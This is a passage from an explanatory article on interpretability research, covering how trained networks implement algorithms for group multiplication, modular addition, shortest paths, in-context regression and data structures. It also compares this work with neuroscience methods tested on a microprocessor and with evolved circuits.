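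Chughtai and colleagues proposed one algorithm for every finite group. It relies on the fact that matrices, which are grids of numbers, can stand in for the elements of a group. Multiplying the matrices for *a* and *b* then gives the matrix for the combined element *ab*. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation, and most groups have several. The proposed algorithm looks up the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiplies them, and gives each candidate *c* the score

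tr(ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*)ρ(*c*)⁻¹),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when *c* = *ab*. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, with one representation per frequency, and the score is twice the Clock's, so the Clock is a special case.

In one S5 network, two representations accounted for nearly everything in the embeddings. One assigns each rearrangement +1 or −1, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other assigns it a four-by-four matrix. Removing the four-by-four product from the neurons raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, but this product accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the neurons that were supposed to compute it.

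Chughtai and colleagues then trained networks on S5 from 50 seeds. The networks differed in which representations they used and how many. Across seven groups and two architectures, the researchers found the same general algorithm every time. They concluded that weak universality holds but strong universality does not.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the S5 set-up and reached a different conclusion. Its explanation uses cosets, which are equal-sized batches of group elements. For example, sorting the six orders of three cards by the position of card C gives three batches of two. Stander and colleagues found that nearly every neuron's inputs depended only on which batch each rearrangement belonged to.

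A neuron of this kind can check, for example, whether object 1 ends up in place 5. One rearrangement moves object 1 to some intermediate place, and the other moves the contents of some place to place 5. Object 1 ends up in place 5 only if those two places are the same. The neuron assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places, then subtracts one place's number from the other's, which gives zero exactly when the places match. Twenty-five such checks, one for each object and place, are enough to identify any of the 120 rearrangements.

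ReLU sets the negative differences to zero, so the network needs extra neurons with the signs reversed. Stander and colleagues reasoned that an absolute value would work better. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value in 128 trained networks, without retraining them, the average loss fell from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account does not predict this improvement. They also found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from the simple +1 and −1 case, and argued that most of the earlier evidence fits the coset account equally well.

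In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons fit together. The matrices of a representation can rearrange a small set of points among themselves. These points can be the corners of a tetrahedron for rearrangements of four objects, or five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions for rearrangements of five. The network has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of points, so a set of five needs at least 25. The inputs to such a neuron depend on a single representation and are constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that any function with both properties must come from such a set of points.

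Their account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks used one four-by-four representation much more often than another of the same size. The smallest set of points for the less common one has ten members, so that representation needs 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues then turned the explanations into programs that compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 S5 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. The coset explanation never gave a useful guarantee. That doesn't prove it wrong, because the program has to use the worst case for anything an explanation leaves open. But Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that cosets could not explain and got results in the same direction, so those experiments support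 the coset explanation less than they seem to.

For roughly half the networks, the new explanation gave no useful guarantee either. Many of these had a different structure, for instance with some pairs of points missing. So the best available account of this task fits about half of the runs, even though the runs differ only in their random starting weights.

### One description for many networks

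Researchers can also look for agreement by describing the algorithm more abstractly. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph that is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the graph's points in a list or a queue.

Their template comes from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Suppose an answer modulo 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 satisfies both in the range 0 to 90.

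A prime modulus such as 113 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so networks use an approximate version. At frequency 14, where numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours, a neuron that responds strongly to an answer of 37 also responds to 29 and 45. McCracken and colleagues call such a run of neighbours an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to a different run, and the right answer is the number those runs share.

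They proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the counts in trained Clock, Pizza and attention-free networks followed that curve. They tested networks with one to four layers, and in most of them could replace the neurons with fitted waves without losing accuracy. In one exception, which nobody has explained, a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding uses every available frequency. Adding either an embedding or another layer cuts the number to a handful.

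McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group, but they did not test the groups between modular addition and full rearrangement. Their description also leaves out how a network combines *a* and *b*, which is why it fits both the Clock and the Pizza.

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for agreement without guessing the algorithm first. The method has three steps:

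1. Record a layer's activations on many inputs, along with how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each activation. A matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, then ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them and how much the output depends on them. The top few directions form the "core".
2. Keep only the core, and check that the network still works. Then remove only the core, and check that performance falls to about chance.
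3. Fit a matrix that predicts how the core's state changes from one step to the next, and compute its eigenvalues. These numbers describe the motion, such as rotation or decay, and don't depend on the choice of coordinates.

Schiffman first trained three small transformers on sequences from a random process with four states. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 3/4 and otherwise moves to the next one. Each network had 64 dimensions, and three of them formed its core. Removing the other 61 left accuracy at 74.8%, while removing the core lowered it to between 24% and 26%, where chance is 25%.

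The three cores were nearly perpendicular to one another, with an overlap of about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet their contents matched closely after a change of coordinates, with correlations of 0.93 or higher in all three dimensions. Their eigenvalues were also almost the same as those of the process, 0.75 ± 0.25i and 0.5.

High correlations alone would prove little, because even random three-dimensional slices of these networks had a best correlation of 0.89. The third correlation is more informative because, in a larger set of 12 networks, it averaged 0.95 for the cores and 0.16 for random slices.

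On addition modulo 53, the fitted matrices became rotations when the networks grokked, although the method wasn't designed to look for waves. The three networks used different rotations. With further training under weight decay, their cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the number of rotations approached the maximum of 26. Schiffman's explanation is that spreading the computation over all the rotations minimizes the total size of the weights. The details of a network's algorithm can therefore change long after it has solved the task.

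Schiffman also studied six language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In each model, one direction largely controlled whether it chose a singular or plural verb. After "The key next to the cabinets", flipping that direction in one model cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Positions along this direction correlated between model families at 0.62 to 0.94.

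Completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" was a harder task and needed two connected cores, with 16 to 143 dimensions in total. When a matrix linking the two cores in one model was translated into another model's coordinates, it predicted on average 60% of the other model's response to a change, compared with 77% for that model's own matrix. These results suggest that large models share some structure, but finding a direction that stores singular or plural only identifies a variable and doesn't reveal the procedure that sets it.

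### Where networks agree

Networks agree most closely in their use of the task's own mathematics. Networks that add on a circle use rotations, and networks that combine rearrangements use representations and cosets. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for this by proving that gradient descent leads two-layer networks towards representations. For groups in which order doesn't matter, it also shows that the random starting weights spread the neurons across the available representations.

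Below that level, networks differ in which frequencies or representations they use and how many, and possibly in how they combine the inputs. They also differ in where they store the result. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 recurrent networks that track, with 100% accuracy, whether a sequence of zeros and ones has had an odd or even number of ones so far. The smallest set of neurons that reliably carries the answer has two neurons in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

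Individual weights agree least across training runs, and in Schiffman's three small transformers they had almost nothing in common. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which covers toy models and the small language model Pythia-70m, suggests that separate runs learn the same features but represent them along different directions, so a rotation makes the activations match while the weights still look unrelated.

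Someone who has extracted the algorithm from one modular addition network can therefore look for waves in the next. They still have to work out which frequencies the new network uses and how it combines them, and they may find no circles.

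## Has training found algorithms that nobody had written down?

The networks in the last two sections learned tasks that ordinary programs already handle, so nobody needs the wave method to solve them. Reading weights would matter more to computer science if it revealed procedures that people didn't already have. We can judge each case by asking whether someone has written the procedure out and run it without the network, whether it was new, and whether it beats earlier methods. The wave method passes the first test, arguably passes the second, and fails the third.

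### Shortest paths from eigenvectors

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim to have found a new algorithm. They trained small transformers to find shortest paths in graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) with lines (edges) between some of them. The graphs had up to ten nodes. The input lists the edges and nodes, followed by a start and a target, and the network writes out the nodes of a path one at a time. A two-layer network got 99.42% right on graphs that were not in the training data, while a one-layer network could not learn the task.

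The method Cohen and colleagues wrote down for the network, Spectral Line Navigation, gives every edge a position in space and then walks towards the target. They found no sign that the network works outwards from the start and keeps a record of the distances, as textbook methods do.

The positions come from the line graph, in which each edge of the original graph becomes a node, and two of these nodes are neighbours if the original edges share an endpoint. For example, a triangle ABC with a fourth node, D, attached to C has the edges AB, BC, AC and CD. In the line graph, every pair of these are neighbours except AB and CD.

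The next step is a table called the normalised Laplacian. It has 1 on the diagonal, 0 for edges that do not meet, and −1/√(*mn*) for edges that do, where *m* and *n* are their numbers of neighbours. Here AB and CD have two neighbours each, and BC and AC have three:

| | AB | BC | AC | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AB** | 1 | −0.41 | −0.41 | 0 |
| **BC** | −0.41 | 1 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| **AC** | −0.41 | −0.33 | 1 | −0.41 |
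| **CD** | 0 | −0.41 | −0.41 | 1 |

An eigenvector of this table is a list of numbers, one per edge, that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues change little between well-connected neighbours, so using them as coordinates, which is called a spectral embedding, puts nearby edges close together. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and the method skips it because its eigenvector reflects only how many neighbours each edge has. The next eigenvalue in this example is 1, and its eigenvector puts AB at 1, BC and AC at 0, and CD at −1.

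To get from A to D, the method repeats three steps:

1. Collect the edges that touch the current node (AB and AC) and those that touch the target (CD).
2. Measure the distance from each edge in the first group to each edge in the second. AB is 2 away from CD, and AC is 1 away.
3. Move along the edge in the first group that came closest. This is AC, which leads to C.

At C, the edge CD is in both groups, so its distance is 0 and the method moves to D next, avoiding the detour through B.

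One coordinate is not always enough. For a path from A to B, the edge AB is in both groups, so its distance is 0. But AC and BC also share a coordinate, so the method can't tell the direct edge from a detour through C. The next eigenvector separates them by putting BC at 1, AC at −1 and the other two edges at 0. Cohen and colleagues needed only one eigenvector for roughly 80% of graphs and used more for the rest. Run without a neural network, the method found the shortest path in 99.32% of test cases.

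That figure may overstate how well the method works. Cohen and colleagues counted how many eigenvectors each graph needed before the method succeeded, which suggests that they chose the number already knowing the right answer. Someone who did not know the shortest path would need another way to choose the number, and might do worse.

The evidence that the network itself works this way is largely correlational. In the second layer, some attention heads focus on edges that touch the current node and others on edges that touch the target, as step 1 requires. To look for the embedding, the researchers reduced the first layer's activations for each edge to their four main directions. The distances between edges had a correlation of 0.92 with the distances in a four-dimensional spectral embedding. But edges that are a few steps apart will be close together in almost any sensible map of a graph,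 so a network that stored plain step counts might also score well. Overwriting the embedding and checking whether the path changes accordingly would be a stronger test.

The similar accuracies add little, since any two methods that are right more than 99% of the time will agree on nearly everything.

Cohen and colleagues made one prediction that held. They expected the network to need more than 45 dimensions, because a graph of ten nodes can have 45 edges and the Laplacian has a row for each. Networks with 64 dimensions learned the task and those with 32 failed. Networks with 32 dimensions could still learn when the graphs had at most 15 or 25 edges, but not when the limit was 35. These results fit the account, but small networks fail at hard tasks for many reasons, and other methods that store something separate for every edge would also need that many dimensions.

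The idea also resembled other work. In 2020 Steinerberger used the Laplacian of the original graph to find shortest paths, and in 2024 Khona and colleagues described a transformer that navigates using distances between nodes. Using the line graph appears to be new, but the method isn't an improvement, because breadth-first search always finds a shortest path in such graphs and needs no eigenvectors.

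### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Other networks have learned procedures for learning. A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. This is called in-context learning. Researchers study a simplified version in which the prompt contains pairs of inputs and labels, (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), that follow a linear rule. The rule changes from prompt to prompt, and the network has to predict the label of a new input, *x*.

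von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, used simplified transformers for this. Ordinary attention converts its comparison scores into weights that add up to 1, while their linear attention uses the raw scores. They noticed that one step of gradient descent, starting from a rule that always predicts zero, gives the prediction

(η/*N*) × Σ *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ · *x*),

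where *N* is the number of examples and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A linear attention head can compute exactly this sum. It compares the new input with each example, which gives *x*ᵢ · *x*, and adds up the labels weighted by the results.

Suppose the rule is *y* = 2*x*, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3 and η is 0.2. The first layer predicts 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3, half the right answer of 6. It also subtracts its predictions for the two examples from their labels, leaving 1 and 2. A second layer applies the same formula to these remainders and adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, for a total of 4.5. Each further layer halves the remaining error.

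Trained layers turned out to perform gradient descent. Apart from a difference in scale, a trained one-layer network's weights matched those that von Oswald and colleagues had worked out by hand, and averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged. On inputs larger than any in training, the network's errors grew just as those of gradient descent did. The evidence is much firmer than in the shortest-path case because it comes from comparing the weights themselves.

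Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent, which led the researchers to a variant they called GD++. Before each step, it also changes the inputs:

*x*ᵢ ← (*I* − γ*XX*ᵀ)*x*ᵢ

Here *X* holds all the example inputs, *I* is the identity matrix and γ is a number learned in training. The change shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. If the inputs have strength 4 in one direction and 1 in another, gradient descent is slow, because a step small enough for the first is too small for the second. With γ = 0.1, the strengths become 1.44 and 0.81, so a single step size works much better for both. With the learning rate and γ tuned for each layer, GD++ matched a trained five-layer network almost perfectly.

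The description of GD++ was new, but the algorithm belongs to a known family. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues proved in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) that, with suitable settings, GD++ converges about as fast as Newton's method, which roughly doubles the number of correct digits at each step once it is close to the answer.

### Adjusting to unknown noise

Vladymyrov and colleagues then made the task harder by adding random noise to the labels. The noise level σ varied from prompt to prompt and was not included in the prompt. If σ is known, the best method is ridge regression, which fits a linear rule but shrinks it towards zero, more strongly when there is more noise. With 20 examples and evenly spread inputs, the shrinking factor is about 20/(20 + σ²), or 0.95 for σ = 1 and 0.44 for σ = 5.

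The researchers trained full networks and also simpler ones with only four adjustable quantities per layer, *a* to *d*. A layer of the simpler kind makes these updates:

- *x*ᵢ ← *x*ᵢ + *a* *Sx*ᵢ + *b* *y*ᵢ*v*
- *y*ᵢ ← *y*ᵢ + *c*(*v* · *x*ᵢ) + *d* *Ly*ᵢ

*S*, *v* and *L* are the sums of *x*ᵢ*x*ᵢᵀ, *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ² over the examples. The *c* term takes the gradient step and the *a* term makes the GD++ correction. When *d* is negative, its term shrinks the labels, and it shrinks them more when they are large, as they tend to be when noisy. The *b* term alters the inputs so that the next gradient step is smaller when the examples fit a straight line badly. Over several layers, the updates also behave a little like momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next one.

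For most noise distributions, the simpler networks did as well as the full ones. When noise levels ranged up to 4 or more, four layers were enough to beat a version of ridge regression that estimates the noise from each prompt. Five or more layers matched or beat a version with two more settings tuned to the problem. The ridge methods also had the advantage of inverting a matrix, which these networks cannot do directly. With gradient descent in place of the inversion, the estimate took about 100 steps to converge, while the transformers needed fewer than ten layers.

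Two formulas and four numbers per layer describe the simpler network completely, so this procedure has been written down. Vladymyrov and colleagues call it novel. Its ingredients are familiar, but the combination may well be new. It is harder to say whether it is better than known methods, because they compared it only with GD++ and forms of ridge regression, on artificial data. They also proved that every layer of such a network has to maintain a linear regression model, so the architecture determined much of the algorithm's form before training set the numbers.

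### A method missing from the teacher

Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, showed that a network can move from the algorithm it was taught to a faster one. Their transformer uses chain of thought (CoT), writing out intermediate steps before its final answer. Each step is an estimate *w* of the hidden linear rule. In the first stage of training, the network copies the successive estimates of gradient descent. In the second, it no longer has gradient descent to copy and is scored on how far each of its estimates is from the true rule.

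After the second stage, the estimates closely followed the heavy-ball method:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − αₜ*g*ₜ + βₜ(*w*ₜ − *w*ₜ₋₁)

The first part is gradient descent, with gradient *g*ₜ and step size αₜ. The last term is momentum. In the example with *y* = 2*x*, gradient descent estimated the slope as 1 after one step and 1.5 after two. Adding half of the previous step would have made the second estimate 2, the correct slope.

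Cai and Cao tested the network in 12 and 16 dimensions with up to 24 steps, and it matched a well-tuned heavy-ball method in both. A network trained through only the first stage performed like gradient descent, as did one without markers for which step it was on. Training broke down when it started with the second stage. For a more restricted setting, they proved that the later estimates approximate those of the heavy-ball method, one step behind.

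The heavy-ball method dates from 1964, so the network rediscovered it, and the proof helps explain why. Each estimate the network can produce is a polynomial in a matrix computed from the inputs, and no polynomial of the same degree does better on average than the heavy-ball method with the best coefficients. Training that reduces the error far enough must therefore end up close to that method. The result still shows that a network can outperform its teacher, though only for linear attention and a problem whose best solution people already knew.

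### Networks trained as optimisers

Gradient descent can also train a network to act as an optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, trained recurrent networks as optimisers on four tasks, from linear regression to an image classifier with 82,250 parameters. The network receives the gradient for one parameter at a time and outputs the change to make. On every task, the trained optimiser reached a lower average loss over the run than three standard optimisers, each using the best of 2,500 settings.

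To see how it worked, they froze the hidden state and plotted the network's output against the gradient. In plain gradient descent this plot is a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. The learned optimisers differed from it in ways that specialists would recognise:

- The line flattened at both ends, which limits the effect of very large gradients. This is known as gradient clipping.
- The line moved up or down depending on earlier gradients, which is momentum.
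- In two of the tasks, the slope changed over time even with no gradients coming in. This amounts to a learning rate schedule, which people usually set by hand.

They also found a mechanism they had not seen before. If the gradient stays constant, the hidden state settles at a point that depends on the gradient, and these points form an S-shaped curve. Large gradients push the state towards the ends of the curve, where the slope of the plot is shallower and the learning rate is therefore lower. Standard optimisers such as RMSProp achieve a similar effect by a different method, keeping a running record of squared gradients.

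The learned optimisers beat known methods on the tasks they were trained on, but nobody turned these findings about their mechanisms into an optimiser that runs without the network. Maheswaranathan and colleagues wrote that they still lacked a complete picture of how the mechanisms fit together, and suggested that symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit given data, might produce a compressed version.

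*AutoHebb* (Levine, van Dijk and Kay, 2026) does give written algorithms, though for a simpler problem. Its networks keep changing some of their own weights as they work, and a separate part of each network controls how strongly those weights change. In one task, eight items have a hidden ranking. The network is first shown only pairs that are adjacent in the ranking and gets feedback on its choices. It then has to judge pairs it has never been shown.

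Levine and colleagues removed components until they had the simplest network that could still do this. It stores one number for each item and subtracts one item's number from the other's. After each choice, it updates only the numbers of the two items shown. Chess ratings work in much the same way.

A harder task is to join two separately learned rankings after seeing only the pair that connects them. The simplest network that can do this needs changeable weights in two layers. One layer recalls which items have appeared alongside the current ones, and the network uses the results for those items too. The best full network scored 98.6% on new pairs and 97.6% on joined rankings, compared with 87.8% and 83.8% for the best of eight other learning models. The written algorithms describe the stripped-down networks, which these scores don't cover.

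### Data structures

In *Discovering Data Structures*, Salemohamed, Charlin and colleagues (2024) trained two networks together to store and search data. The first puts a set of items in order. The second has a limited number of lookups to find the item closest to a query. Their only training signal is which item is the right answer.

With 100 numbers and seven lookups, the first network learned to put 99.5% of the numbers in their correct sorted positions. The design included a sorting step, so the network only had to supply the ranks. The second network learned to start its search near the query's likely position, much as a person opens a dictionary near the back to find "zebra". This is close to interpolation search, which dates from 1957. On data chosen to give no such clues, the network learned something like binary search, which checks the middle item and discards half of the remaining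 items each time.

Points in a plane have no natural sorted order, and the networks sometimes learned to arrange them much like a k-d tree, which splits the points at the median of one coordinate, then at the median of the other, and so on. On evenly spread points, they found another arrangement that put nearby points next to each other. This arrangement gave the right answer 75% of the time with six lookups, compared with 52% for a k-d tree. In 30 dimensions, with a single lookup, the solution resembled locality-sensitive hashing, a standard technique that puts similar items in the same bucket.

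Training led to a usable improvement on a different task, estimating how often each item occurs in a long stream. The standard CountMinSketch algorithm saves memory by making items share counters. When an item arrives, the algorithm adds 1 to its counter in each of several rows, and its estimate is the lowest of those counters. This sharing often makes the estimates too high. The network trained on this task learned a similar method but added less than 1 each time.

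This can help when items share a counter. Suppose an item occurs 10 times and shares its only counter with others that occur 10 times in total. Adding 1 each time gives an estimate of 20, while adding 0.5 gives 10, which is correct. But if the item had the counter to itself, adding 0.5 would give an estimate of 5. The changed algorithm therefore loses the original's guarantee that it will never undercount.

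Salemohamed and colleagues made this change to the ordinary algorithm by hand and tried it on a stream of 30 million internet addresses. With the best increment for each memory size, it did up to about 1.9 times better than the original. The modified algorithm ran without a network, so an idea from a small trained network was now used in a conventional program that handles real data. This case comes closer than any other here to passing all three tests, although it changes only one number in a known algorithm. Aamand and colleagues had independently reached a similar idea without reading it from a network.

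### Chess concepts without an algorithm

Researchers can also learn something new from a network without recovering a procedure. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) still found that many of its internal representations correspond closely to concepts human players use.

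Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero's internal representations for concepts that human players do not have, without deciding beforehand what those concepts might be. They kept the concepts that were new and teachable, then taught them to four grandmasters using chess positions that illustrate each one. All four got better at solving such positions. The researchers first reported this result in a 2023 preprint.

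Four players are a small sample, and solving selected positions is not the same as winning more games. But these players were among the strongest in the world, and they learned something from the internals of a network trained without a human teacher. They learned a way of seeing certain positions, which does not specify how to calculate a move and is not enough to program a chess engine.

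## How does this work resemble earlier studies of algorithms?

Once a learned algorithm is written down, computer scientists can study it like any other, proving things about it and counting its steps. Nobody can do this for AlphaZero's chess concepts, because nobody has turned them into a procedure. Finding a learned algorithm has more in common with neuroscience and software reverse engineering than with earlier studies of algorithms.

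### Proofs and operation counts

In *Algorithms in Modern Mathematics and Computer Science*, Knuth (1980) described computer science as primarily the study of algorithms. He used "algorithm" broadly, to mean any well-defined process together with the structure of the data it works on. A process can meet this definition even if no one designed it, so learned algorithms qualify.

The field's habits of proving results and looking for ways to calculate with fewer steps are much older than computers. Al-Khwarizmi, the ninth-century scholar whose name gave us the word "algorithm", added a proof of the Pythagorean theorem where an earlier Hebrew text had only stated it. Al-Biruni, who was born in 973, found a shorter way to add up the grains of wheat on a chessboard when the first square has one grain and each later square has twice as many as the one before. Adding up the 64 squares takes 63 additions.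 He showed that you can get the same total by starting with 16, squaring it four times in a row and subtracting 1, which gives 18,446,744,073,709,551,615.

As with earlier algorithms, researchers can prove that a learned algorithm is correct and count the operations it uses. The running-maximum algorithm that ARC found stores its result as the sum of two neurons. If that sum is *m* when the number *x* arrives, the new sum is *m* + max(0, *x* − *m*), which is the larger of *x* and *m*. So if the sum starts at zero, it always equals the largest number so far (or zero, if every number is negative), however long the list is. Each new number requires an addition, a subtraction and a comparison, while an ordinary program needs only the comparison.

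But this proof is about the written rule, and ARC's network follows that rule only approximately. The network can therefore make mistakes that the rule cannot. Programmers rarely face this problem, because the computer runs the same program they prove things about.

Machine learning researchers mostly compare systems by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. A system that scores 99% is usually right on problems like those in the test, but the score isn't enough to predict which other problems it will get wrong, or whether its method works on longer inputs.

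Olah and colleagues report that some researchers want to judge interpretability methods by benchmarks too. Olah's group would rather study a network as a biologist studies an organism, and make claims about it that an experiment could prove false. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights. If the circuit is small enough, mathematics alone can show whether a claim about it is true. However, claims this rigorous cover only a tiny part of what a large network does.

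### Programs as experiments

Studying programs by experiment is also an old idea. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), the artificial intelligence pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon argued that every new program is an experiment, and that researchers can open it up to see why it behaved as it did. If a theorem-proving program gets stuck searching too many possible steps, researchers can find out why by running it a few times and reading the code, without building a hundred copies and collecting statistics.

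Interpretability researchers also want to learn from inspection what they could not learn from scores alone. But Newell and Simon were discussing programs that people had designed. A trained network contains a great many numbers and no explanation of them, so inspection, which Newell and Simon could treat as the easy part, becomes the main research problem.

They also pointed out that whole sciences can rest on short, general statements, such as the doctrine that living things are made of cells. Such statements can be useful even if they have exceptions. For example, the germ theory gave doctors a particular kind of cause to look for, even though many diseases have other causes.

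The claim that networks consist of features and circuits could become a statement of this kind. Olah and colleagues modelled their claims on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form in much the same way as crystals, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues' third claim was universality, and so far the evidence from small networks supports only a weak version of it.

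### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists, like interpretability researchers, study a system that nobody designed. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr set out three levels at which one can understand such a system:

- The *computational* level is the problem the system solves, such as adding two numbers modulo 113.
- The *algorithmic* level is the procedure it uses, such as rotating around a circle.
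- The *implementation* level is the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. For a trained network, the counterpart is its particular neurons and weights.

Marr's levels help make sense of the disagreements about universality. Two networks can solve the same problem and share most of an algorithm while having completely different weights. But the levels only describe what a full explanation would include, not how to find one.

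Interpretability researchers can gather data much more easily than neuroscientists can. Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages. Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network, without noise, on as many inputs as they like. They also know the strength of every connection, which even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would leave out. They can repeat any intervention exactly, and they can change one weight while leaving everything else as it was. In a living brain, by contrast, other regions may take over the work of a damaged one.

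An experiment on a computer chip shows that these advantages are not enough. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik inspired it with an essay asking whether a biologist could fix a radio. As Brown (2014) retells it in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an engineer would trace the components and draw a circuit diagram, while a biologist would get a hundred radios, remove one transistor from each, and note which ones made a peculiar buzzing noise.

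In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) took a similar approach, applying standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and built a simulation of its 3,510 transistors that was accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as if they were an animal's behaviours.

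First they damaged one transistor at a time, by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. The damage made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, and stopped just one game for another 186. The transistors do simple jobs, such as forming part of a circuit that adds two bits, and one game happened to need those jobs during start-up when the others did not. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from these results that the chip has *Donkey Kong* transistors.

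Other methods also produced results that looked meaningful but explained little:

| Method | Result | What engineers know about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | All the transistors are physically of one type |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors closely track brightness | The five examples shown do not directly control brightness |
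| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Infer which regions influence which | In *Pitfall*, the accumulator does not affect the registers | It does affect them |
| Reduce all activity to six components | Some components follow the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip processes information |

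Jonas and Kording drew two lessons from this. One is that more data will not be enough to understand the brain, since they had complete data on a far simpler system. The other is that neuroscientists should first try their methods on systems they already understand. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, takes up the second lesson and proposes testing these methods on artificial networks. Interpretability researchers can test their own methods on transformers that Tracr compiles from known algorithms.

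The experiment does not show that damaging parts of a system is useless. Jonas and Kording simulated only ten seconds of each game, with nobody playing, and thought they would have learned more from the damage if the chip had been repeating a single operation. They also said they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. The modular addition network met both conditions, since it performed only one task and its analysts knew enough about waves to recognise them. The analysts then removed whole frequencies that were important according to their explanation, which is a much more informative test than removing neurons one by one.

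### Algorithms that nobody designed

Artificial evolution, like gradient descent, can produce working systems that nobody designed. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used it to configure a chip made of identical logic cells. Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes the task, which was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 cells and no clock. This is hard because a signal passes through each cell in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone takes a thousandth of a second.

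A string of 1,800 bits determined how the cells were connected and what each one did. Thompson started with 50 random strings, tried each on the real chip, and scored it by how much the chip's average output voltage differed between the two tones. He copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and made the rest by mixing and mutating strings, picking higher-scoring ones more often. After about 4,100 generations, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

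Earlier attempts had failed because Thompson scored only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, so small improvements did not raise the score. Gradient descent likewise needs an error that can shrink a little at a time.

Thompson used a form of ablation to find out which cells mattered, fixing the outputs of as many as possible without changing the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 cells had to be left free. Some of them had no connected path to the output, yet fixing one of these severely damaged performance. Thompson suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also made errors when the chip was much warmer or colder than during evolution, and it did about 7% worse when moved to another part of the same chip.

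Human engineers avoid such designs because they could not work them out on paper. They divide a system into parts that they can understand separately, limit how the parts interact, and combine them into larger ones. Thompson selected his evolved circuits only by their behaviour, so the circuits did not have to be divided this way. Training also adjusts a neural network mainly according to its error, so there is no general reason to expect neat modules.

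Trained networks can also depend on the conditions of their training, like the transformers that apparently sorted by counting symbols from a small, fixed alphabet. But they are easier to analyse than Thompson's circuit in one important way, because a neuron can affect the output only through the network's arithmetic, not through hidden electrical effects, and researchers can read every number in that arithmetic.

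The computer scientist Bernard Chazelle thinks evolution has also produced algorithms. *Natural Algorithms and Influence Systems* (Chazelle, 2012) uses the term "natural algorithms" for processes such as the flocking of birds, and studies them with the tools of computer science. In one model, each bird keeps adjusting its velocity to match those of the birds within a certain distance. Chazelle proved that the birds always end up in stable flocks that never meet again.

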